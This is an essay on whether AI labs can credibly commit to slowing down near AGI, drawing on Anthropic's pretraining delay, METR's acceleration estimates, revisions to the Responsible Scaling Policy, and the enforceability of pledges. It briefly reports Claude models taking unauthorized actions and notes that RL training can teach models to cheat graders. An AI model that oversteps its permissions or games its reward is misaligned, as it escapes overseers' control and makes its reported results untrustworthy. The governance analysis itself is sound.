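# Committing an AI Lab to Slow Down Near AGI, and Preparing to Do It

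## What slowing down means inside an AI lab

In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to meet a higher safety standard first, as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making such a model, and a company that delays it loses time that its rivals may use. Several AI developers, usually called labs, have said that they would slow or stop work if their models became too dangerous, and some have since rewritten those pledges. It is still unclear whether a lab can bind itself in advance to slow down as its models approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and what it must have ready for the promise to mean anything. AGI is AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people.

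Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes on AI governance, included a commitment to slow down near the end in his list of what an ideal lab would do. The lab would also publish less of the research that leads towards dangerous systems, guard its secrets, release models slowly, and prepare to coordinate with other labs "near the end". As a simplification, he treated the end as one critical deployment. Its outcome would depend on how much good alignment research (work on making models pursue what their makers intend) people had done by then, and on how much the lab would sacrifice to make that one model safe. Extra time near the end would increase both. But Stein-Perlman was asking what he would do if he ran a leading lab and knew he would stay in control of it. The commitment needs more than good intentions in a real lab, whose head has investors, a board, staff who can leave and competitors a few months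 behind.

### From pretraining to release

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the lab's computers process a huge amount of text and other data. The model predicts each next piece of text, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. After weeks or months on many thousands of chips, the lab has a model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably do what people ask.

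Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, inside a simulated workspace called an environment. A grader, often another program, scores each attempt, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. This teaches the model to work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools, but it can also teach the model to cheat if cheating scores well.

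Next, staff and outside evaluators test what the model can do and whether it does things nobody asked for. The lab then puts the model to work on its own code and experiments, a stage called internal deployment, and finally releases it to customers. These stages overlap, since labs test throughout and use models internally long before the public sees them. When METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it found that three unreleased models were behind the company's recent gains. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that their training runs ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October.

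A lab can slow each of these stages separately, with different effects. Holding back a release keeps a model from customers and criminals, but the lab's engineers keep using it, so this doesn't necessarily delay its successor. Holding back internal deployment does slow the successor. Delaying pretraining doesn't affect existing models, which the lab can keep improving with RL.

Anthropic did several of these things in 2026. Apart from the pretraining delay, it postponed the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and it held up the full internal deployment of an advanced model for more testing and monitoring (UA.News, *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*). Earlier, after Claude models had taken unauthorized actions, the company continued some training but stopped it in certain environments until it could install real-time monitoring and harden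 its sandboxes, the sealed-off computers in which agents run (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

Internal deployment is the stage outsiders most easily overlook. By Anthropic's own count, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. A public debate about releases would miss all of that activity. METR had already treated internal deployment as a risk in its own right when it assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

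### Slowdowns and pauses, chosen or imposed

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast a lab makes or uses more capable models. A pause is a slowdown in which a named activity stops completely for a time. Naming the activity matters because "Anthropic paused" could mean that work stopped on one set of RL environments or across the whole company. The six-week delay was a pause in the pretraining of one model but only a slowdown for the company as a whole, because research and development continued on a smaller scale.

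Much of the disagreement over pausing comes from not saying what would be paused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He was referring to AI development as a whole. His reasons were that authoritarian states might get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks it possible to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads the first reason as an objection to an American pause that China does not join, and complains that Amodei doesn't say whether he would want a pause that bound everybody. He also finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it could no longer build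 safely. This second complaint is more damaging to a promise to slow down, because the promise commits a lab to very little if the lab cannot say what would change its mind.

It also matters whether the lab or the law imposes the slowdown. A lab that slows voluntarily can speed up again whenever it chooses, perhaps on the day a rival releases something better. A law can bind the rivals too, and can prevent the lab from deciding for itself when to resume. Amodei has proposed both kinds of restraint. UA.News reports that Anthropic will try out a 14-day waiting period before it uses new advanced models to make future ones more capable, and that he wants the law to set a pause of 60 to 90 days. Agreements among labs fall between voluntary restraint and law, and some of them would need government support to be lawful.

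### Where "near AGI" begins

OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, as Axios notes in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Amodei has set a higher bar, and a model that meets OpenAI's definition could still fall well short of it. The powerful AI that he thought might be two years away would be "better than humans at essentially everything", as Semafor quotes him in *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*.

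Neither definition identifies a specific day on which a lab reaches AGI. Economically valuable work covers thousands of occupations, and a model may be far better than people in one and unreliable in another. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke openly of AGI's arrival. Days later, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. That same month, Anthropic reported that Claude was not yet working fully autonomously in any part of AI research that the company had measured. These statements are about different companies' models, but they could all be true of a single model.

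"Near AGI" is a region, and people will disagree about whether a lab has entered it. A narrower and more useful question for a lab deciding whether to slow down is how much of the work of building the next model is done by its current models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a scale for this, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

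### AI that helps to build AI

The region matters partly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. People use the phrase in a stronger and a weaker sense, which explains some apparent contradictions. The Indian Express reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without any human intervention, which no lab claims to have. Amodei (2026) uses it for the whole process, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay, that it "is starting to happen" across the industry. Anthropic describes the steps in *When AI builds itself*. Staff first copied snippets of code from chatbots, then worked with agents that edited whole files, and now use agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives no date for the last step, "closing the loop", in which agents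 would build and train models.

Some invented numbers show why the dynamic worries people. Suppose one generation of models takes twelve months to build at the old speed. If AI doubles the speed and the gain stops there, every later generation takes six months. If each new generation doubles the speed again, the next three take six months, three months and six weeks, and the lab builds four generations in under two years instead of the four years they would take at the old speed. Which pattern is more realistic depends on what AI cannot speed up, such as the supply of chips or the time an experiment takes to run. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of major obstacles of this kind at Anthropic for the next twelve months, but it changed its view of them several times during the work and has no confidence in that conclusion.

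METR's report of 5 November 2026 has the latest estimate of the speed-up. After about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR judged that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with wide uncertainty. If the central estimate is right, a week's delay now holds back nearly as much progress as two weeks' delay did in the earlier period.

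In September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The technical report it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as thezvi recalled in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Someone outside the lab who looked only at released models would therefore have seen less of the change. The interval around METR's estimate includes all of these figures, so the evidence for some acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

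Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures AI's share of the company's AI research and development. In August 2026, it put Claude at AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", for 26% of that work, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

These are the labs' own measurements. Anthropic built its index by having AI rate Slack messages and other work records, a weakness the company admits, as Business Today noted in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that its argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions. In informal Slack polls in October, employees with the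 best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even a true twelvefold gain for individuals would not make the company twelve times as fast. If half the work of making a model went twelve times as fast and the other half did not speed up, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that this means each researcher's effective output more than doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with him.

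METR's November report is the closest thing to an outside check, but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. The company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it might help other developers go faster. METR could still say that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Boston 25 News). The index may overstate the models' abilities because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and it may overstate the acceleration if growth in the earlier period was unusually low. It may understate what is coming if AI takes over more of the research.

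The second reason to focus on this region is that its models are the most useful to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compares research on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the behaviour that worries researchers. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is his judgement, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. Time alone may also not be enough. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and is not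 clearly on track to have one.

A lab near AGI wants its safety researchers to have the newest model immediately, but it may also want to keep that model away from the people building the next one. A waiting period like Anthropic's is meant to separate those uses, and it can work only if the lab controls internal deployment closely enough to tell them apart.

### An invented lab

Real labs publish too little about their staffing and costs to calculate fully what a slowdown takes, so this section uses an invented lab. It has 2,000 technical staff, of whom 400 work on safety and security. It earns $4 billion a month and spends $1 billion a month on computing for training and research. Its lead over its nearest rival is 13 weeks. That is reasonable for an American lab because the leading ones are often only a few months apart, while the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six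 to twelve months, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

The $1 billion a month comes to about $230 million a week, most of which the lab would owe even if the chips were idle. If the lab stopped all work on more capable models for six weeks and the rival kept its pace, the lead would shrink from 13 weeks to seven. Pausing only pretraining would shrink the lead less, because RL and smaller experiments would keep improving the lab's existing models.

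## Whether a promise made in advance can bind a lab

A lab with a 13-week lead can promise today to give up six of those weeks if its safeguards ever fall behind its models. The promise is easy to make, but by the time the safeguards do fall behind, the lab will probably have a more valuable model and a closer rival, and its managers will have strong reasons to think slowing down would be a mistake this time. Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan that is best when people make it stops being best when they have to carry it out, even if nobody lied and nothing unexpected happened.

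### Why sincere promises fail

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, describes a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will identify him to the police. The victim gladly promises to keep quiet. Both would be better off if the kidnapper could believe him, but they both know that once the victim is free, he will have no reason to stay silent. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to a crime of his own, or to commit one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then reveal that crime if the victim went to the police, which gives the victim a reason to keep his promise.

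Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found the same difficulty in government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain and says it won't pay for dams. Once the houses are up, though, protecting them is the sensible thing to do. People foresee this and build, so the government ends up with both the houses and the dams, although it chose reasonably at each step. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government can do better by following a fixed rule than by choosing whatever looks best each time.

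To apply this to a lab, suppose it loses 10 units by slowing down, through missed sales, idle chips and a shorter lead. It gains 12 units of safety if its rivals slow down too, but only 4 if they don't, because a rival's unsafe model can still cause the same harm. Continuing at full speed counts as zero.

| | Rivals slow too | Rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from slowing | 12 | 4 |
| Cost of slowing | 10 | 10 |
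| Net result | +2 | −6 |

If its rivals slow, the lab gains 2 and needs no promise. If it slows alone, it loses 6. Suppose it has publicly promised to slow down whatever its rivals do, and would lose P units by breaking that promise. If its rivals don't slow, it will keep the promise only if P is more than 6.

The lab usually won't know what its rivals will do. If it thinks they will slow with probability q, its expected gain from slowing is 12q + 4(1 − q) − 10, or 8q − 6. Without a penalty, slowing is the better choice only if q is above 75%. A penalty of 2 lowers that threshold to 50%. A mild penalty can therefore change the decision of a lab that thinks its rivals will probably slow, but not of one that is sure they won't.

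The lab itself may want P to be large. Suppose a believable promise immediately earns it 8 units of trust from recruits, customers and officials who would otherwise keep their distance. If the lab later keeps the promise alone, it loses 6 units and still ends up 2 ahead. But once it has the 8 units, it does better by breaking the promise and keeping them all. Recruits and officials can foresee this, so they withhold their trust and the lab gains nothing. A penalty above 6 that the lab could not escape would make its promise believable and leave it 2 units better off, much as the victim's confession leaves him better off.

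The model's units measure value to the lab, so they count harm to others only as far as the lab cares about it. The lab would still break its promise if slowing down left it a net 6 units worse off but gave the public 100. The model also assumes that a lab gains nothing by carrying on while its rivals slow, although it might well pull ahead. If that advantage were worth 5 units, the lab would do better to carry on than to slow along with its rivals (2 units), and the promise would need a penalty above 3 even in the favourable case.

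A penalty that is large enough when the lab makes the promise may be too small when the promise falls due, because the lab loses more from a week's delay as it grows and its models improve. The lab may also learn in the meantime that the promise was unwise. Finally, somebody has to decide whether the condition for slowing down has been met. If the lab decides, it can avoid both the slowdown and the penalty by finding that its models are not yet dangerous enough.

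### Anthropic's pause pledge

The best real test of such a promise is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It set capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which a danger becomes serious, and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last text before a complete rewrite, describes the 2023 policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". If a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to wait for them.

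That summary doesn't mention rivals, but the policy made an exception for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that under version 2.2, if a competitor reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. The pledge was therefore less absolute than many people remember, although it ordinarily meant that Anthropic would stop if it had to.

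Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and withdrew the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. None of the four revisions made by July restored it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strict safety standards are now in the second group, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

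An appendix to version 3.4 lists the cases in which Anthropic still promises to delay. The first is when Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then hold back development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or is close to having such a model can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic will then delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

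In the example, a lab with a comfortable lead loses less by slowing down. If it loses 3 units instead of 10, and gains 4 by slowing alone, it will slow down without any promise. The first condition therefore commits Anthropic to delay roughly when the gains from delay might outweigh the losses anyway, and releases it when the losses grow. The condition may also seldom apply, because the leading American labs are so close together.

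"Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to accelerate it further. METR's November estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up comes close to meeting the second test. The decisive question would then be whether a significant lead existed, which Anthropic itself would judge.

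The company has kept its freedom to do more than it promises. An April revision clarified that it may pause whenever it thinks appropriate, which Anthropic (2026) says was already true under version 3.0. The policy also places some requirements on a decision to continue. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and relies on the argument that its rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must explain the comparison in a published Risk Report and describe what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. Where this argument plays a major role, the board and an outside trust must approve the report. The company can meet all of these requirements while it continues training.

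Anthropic had already changed earlier versions of its policy as obligations came due. After the first year, it reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that rushing made the tests worse. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third-level protections, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the security standard had to stop. Anthropic explains in the changelog that the relevant threats did not depend much on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. Each change has a plausible reason, and Anthropic disclosed them all. But a company that can edit its own policy will tend to weaken it when compliance becomes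 difficult, and it will usually have good reasons for doing so.

### The argument for revisable policies

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic made the February change because stopping model training would not have helped anyone, and unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic makes the same case in the policy, arguing that if one careful developer pauses and the others do not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models.

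Kaplan was describing the right-hand column of the table. But the competition was foreseeable. METR helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and in its original explanation it suggested an exception for companies whose rivals continued. If Anthropic believed from the beginning that stopping alone was pointless, it would have been more accurate to promise to stop only in cases where it would not be alone.

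Holden Karnofsky, speaking for himself, gave the fuller defence. He had worked with METR on the original idea, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted policies that would make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators tested practices to copy, and build agreement about the risks. He thinks none of this required an unbreakable promise, and he regrets that the first version gave the impression of one. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

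Karnofsky objects mainly to the old policy's effects inside the company. The next level of safeguards seemed to require protecting model weights against state-backed attacks, and Anthropic's leaders thought models needing such protection might arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. Staff could put their effort into long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would have severely damaged the company. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he says he felt pressure to find that its models were less capable, or its safeguards better, than they were.

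This is the most persuasive part of his case, and it follows from the model. A large penalty makes a lab keep its promise only if someone acknowledges that the promise now applies. If the lab decides this itself, a larger penalty also gives it a stronger reason to decide wrongly that the promise doesn't apply yet.

Karnofsky also describes a grey zone in which a company can't show that a model is safe but can't convince others that it is dangerous either. Anthropic activated its third-level protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that models posed little risk of helping novices build biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after considerable work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused alone in this zone would look alarmist, and that some rivals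 would treat the pause as an opportunity. He does not rule out a unilateral pause, but he has little confidence that anyone can specify in advance when it would be right.

Karnofsky prefers goals that are ambitious and achievable. One example is the old policy's requirement to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Meeting it required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same standard without a public target. The new policy is meant to repeat this through a published roadmap of safety goals. Missing one would bring embarrassment and perhaps some poor performance reviews, but the company wouldn't have to stop training.

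Critics of the change answered that people had relied on the old promise. One recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and others said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples. The critics argued that if the pledge depended on what rivals did, the text should have said so plainly. A company that can rewrite its conditions whenever its leaders disagree with them has only promised to pause if its leaders still want to. On this view, the pledge gave no protection because it was dropped under competitive pressure, which it was meant to withstand.

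The two sides are partly answering different questions. Karnofsky may be right that a unilateral pause would have been bad policy, in which case the revision corrected a mistake. The critics are right that the promise did not bind Anthropic, because it had no outside enforcer and Anthropic removed it before it ever required a long pause. Karnofsky points out that the revision took about a year of effort, so the policy was somewhat hard to change, but a year's delay in revising a document is a much weaker constraint than a limit on training. He also wrote that he did not expect a policy of this kind to make any leading company slow down significantly and unilaterally.

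Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 came after it withdrew the pledge. That supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself. But nobody could have counted on the delay in February, and a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know beforehand what Anthropic will do.

### Half marks for promises to halt

Other companies had made promises similar to Anthropic's, though Anthropic's was unusually prominent. In a study first published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had issued one after a 2024 government summit on AI in Seoul. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three subject areas, and two more checked the results for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8%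 to 34%, with a median of 18%.

One criterion is whether the company has a clear policy to pause development if it cannot achieve the controls it requires, and not resume until it can. Firm language scores higher than saying the company "may" act. No company scored above 50%.

| Score for the promise to halt | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Nvidia |
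| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

The four leaders fell short in different ways. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at its critical thresholds, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic, scored on version 2.2, promised to pause training more capable models but used weaker language about deployment. Meta would stop only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might no longer have to stop once a competitor offered something similar. xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

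Giving xAI's hedged sentence the same mark as Anthropic's pledge seems generous, and the authors acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write G42's framework. The bigger limitation is that they scored the companies' documents and not what the companies did. Anthropic had the highest overall score of the twelve, yet within months it removed the commitment that had earned its 50%. A good score shows that a company has written down something specific enough for others to hold it to, but not how long the company will keep that commitment in place.

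A lab's leaders usually keep authority over these promises. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including decisions to accept remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final determination. Stelling and colleagues warn about standards that depend on competitors. If several companies each measure their risk against what others offer, one company's weaker standard lowers the baseline for all of them.

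### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI said it would work out the details in individual agreements, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

A lab that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, which is why it loses 6 in the example. The promise was a clever way to address this, because a lab that joins the leader removes a rival from the race and lets the leader take more time. It would have been especially useful if several labs had made it, because each would have known that the others would help when it got close to AGI.

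However, only OpenAI has the right to decide whether a competitor is both well-intentioned and ahead. It could say that no competitor was about to reach AGI first, since its leaders were speaking in September of AGI arriving with their own model. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-conscious company, and Amodei's two-year forecast for powerful AI is near the charter's suggested time limit, but a forecast by a rival's chief executive doesn't establish a better-than-even chance.

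The clause has not stopped OpenAI from competing with Anthropic, and it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by it. OpenAI was a nonprofit with few products when it wrote the charter, but it is now a large business whose investors expect it to win customers from the companies it might have to assist. Even if the clause formally stands, it names no outsider who can invoke it and no penalty for ignoring it, so in the example P is only the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

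### What could make a promise expensive to break

The invented lab gives a rough scale for penalties. Six weeks of idle computing cost it nearly $1.4 billion. If that loss represents the 10 units in the example, the penalty for breaking a promise to slow down alone must exceed 6 units, or about $830 million, for the lab to keep it. This estimate leaves out lost sales and the shorter lead, which would raise the figure.

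**Reputation.** Customers, recruits, journalists and officials can all punish a company that breaks its word by taking their business or trust elsewhere. The size of this penalty isn't fixed in advance, and the record suggests that it is often small. Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that promised at Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A draft of xAI's framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, left the thresholds out.

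Reputational pressure also works unevenly. Anthropic explained its February revision at length and attracted much criticism. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several places and that Google DeepMind had cut details from its framework, both without a clear justification. Such changes are easy to miss, so a company that announces it is weakening a promise may suffer more than one that does so quietly, which would discourage honesty.

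Employees can enforce a promise by leaving or by telling outsiders about a breach. If each departure cost the invented lab $5 million in delay and recruitment, which is only a guess, the loss would pass $830 million after about 170 of its 2,000 technical staff left. That would be a large but conceivable number of departures. The threat is most credible when it comes from the people who train the models.

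Before employees can hold a lab to its promise, they have to know that something is wrong. Anthropic promises to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, to accept anonymous reports of non-compliance, and not to use contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Until July 2026, its policy promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but the company narrowed access to protect sensitive information as its workforce grew. Staff may also prefer speed, especially if they own shares. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he was back within days. A workforce could use the same threat to defeat a slowdown.

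**Contracts.** A published policy normally gives no particular party the right to sue if the lab breaks it. A lab could instead sign a contract with a customer, an insurer or an independent foundation, agreeing to pay a fixed sum if it trained a model past a stated point without the required safeguards. The other party could enforce the agreement in court. A sum of $1 billion would be large enough to matter to the invented lab.

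American and English courts can refuse to enforce an agreed payment for breach if it is out of proportion to the interest it protects, and a foundation might struggle to show that a breach had harmed it by $1 billion. Putting the money with an independent trustee in advance might work better, though lawyers would have to design the arrangement carefully. A second difficulty is that the parties can release each other from the promise. An investor or cloud supplier that profits from fast development has little reason to insist on a pause, so the right to enforce the promise would have to belong to somebody who doesn't profit that way.

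Consumer law is another possible way to enforce a promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against American companies that deceive their customers, and a false statement about safety practices might count as deception. This helps when a company secretly breaks a policy it claims to follow. If the company openly changes the policy first, it is much harder to call the change deceptive.

Several governments now require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks or submit them to a regulator, which gives the state a way to hold developers to their own commitments.

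| Law | Who can enforce it | Maximum fine | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |

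The American fines are tiny compared with the cost of a pause. The invented lab takes in $1 million about every eleven minutes. The fines could add up if regulators counted many violations, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as one under the Californian law. A court case would also bring publicity and might force the company to disclose internal documents, which could easily hurt it more than the fine.

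By contrast, the European maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be $1.44 billion for the invented lab, which has a turnover of $48 billion. That is slightly more than the cost of its six idle weeks. But the lab would multiply the fine by its chance of having to pay, and the expected penalty exceeds $830 million only if that chance is above about 58%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which would be a stronger threat to many companies.

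What these laws enforce matters as much as the size of the fine. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, including for models it uses internally, but it doesn't require the framework to contain a promise to pause. Companies that make fewer or vaguer commitments have less legal exposure, so the law may push them towards the vagueness that the twelve-framework study criticised.

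A company can also keep its most ambitious promises out of the document it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. According to its scaling policy, the company addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate documents like this framework. The conditions for delay described above are in the scaling policy, so it is uncertain whether California could enforce them.

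The European rules come closer to requiring a pause. A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code's safety chapter commits it to continue developing or using a model only if it has found the serious risks acceptable. The AI Office receives the company's framework and can question that finding. But the company proposes its own criteria for what is acceptable, and it can show compliance by other means instead of signing. An official would probably have to prove that the company's judgement was unreasonable, while experts disagree about the risk.

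The easiest lawful way for a lab to escape a promise is still to amend it. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's own policy requires it to publish a revision no later than the day it takes effect. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February 2026, but even if the pledge had been part of the framework the law requires, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text with its reasons, which it did anyway. A rule that any weakening takes effect only after six months' notice would at least prevent a lab from cancelling a promise in the week it came due.

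## When to slow: early, near the threshold, or after it

Even a lab that was certain to keep a commitment to slow down would have to decide when to do it, because it can use each week of its lead only once. If the invented lab uses six weeks of its 13-week lead in spring because somebody is worried about its models, it has seven left in autumn, when its models may be far more worrying. It can regain the six weeks only by going faster than its rival afterwards.

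The lab could stop early, while its models are still well short of being able to do serious harm. It could continue until the next model seems likely to cross a dangerous threshold, such as being able to run a major cyberattack unaided or do most of the lab's own research, and stop just before building it. Or it could build the dangerous model and let safety researchers study it, while withholding it from customers and most of the lab's engineers. These options differ in what safety work a week of delay makes possible, and in the consequences if the lab has misjudged how close it is to the threshold.

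### How much lead there is

Amodei puts the leading American labs a few months apart and Chinese models six to 12 months behind them, as Mathur reports. He has an interest in these estimates, since he wants American labs to slow down without losing to China. But people with different aims give similar ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, found it unclear who was ahead and put any lead at a few months.

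Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and modify them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's six to 12 months, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models. An open model may match a closed one on benchmarks before it is as useful in practice, which would explain part of the difference. Still, a lab that relies on the longer estimate could overestimate the gap by several months.

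Outsiders can compare only the models they know about, and Anthropic's rivals may have unreleased models, as Anthropic did. The hypothetical lab's figure of 13 weeks is therefore a best guess, and the true figure could easily be eight or 18 weeks.

### Plans for spending it

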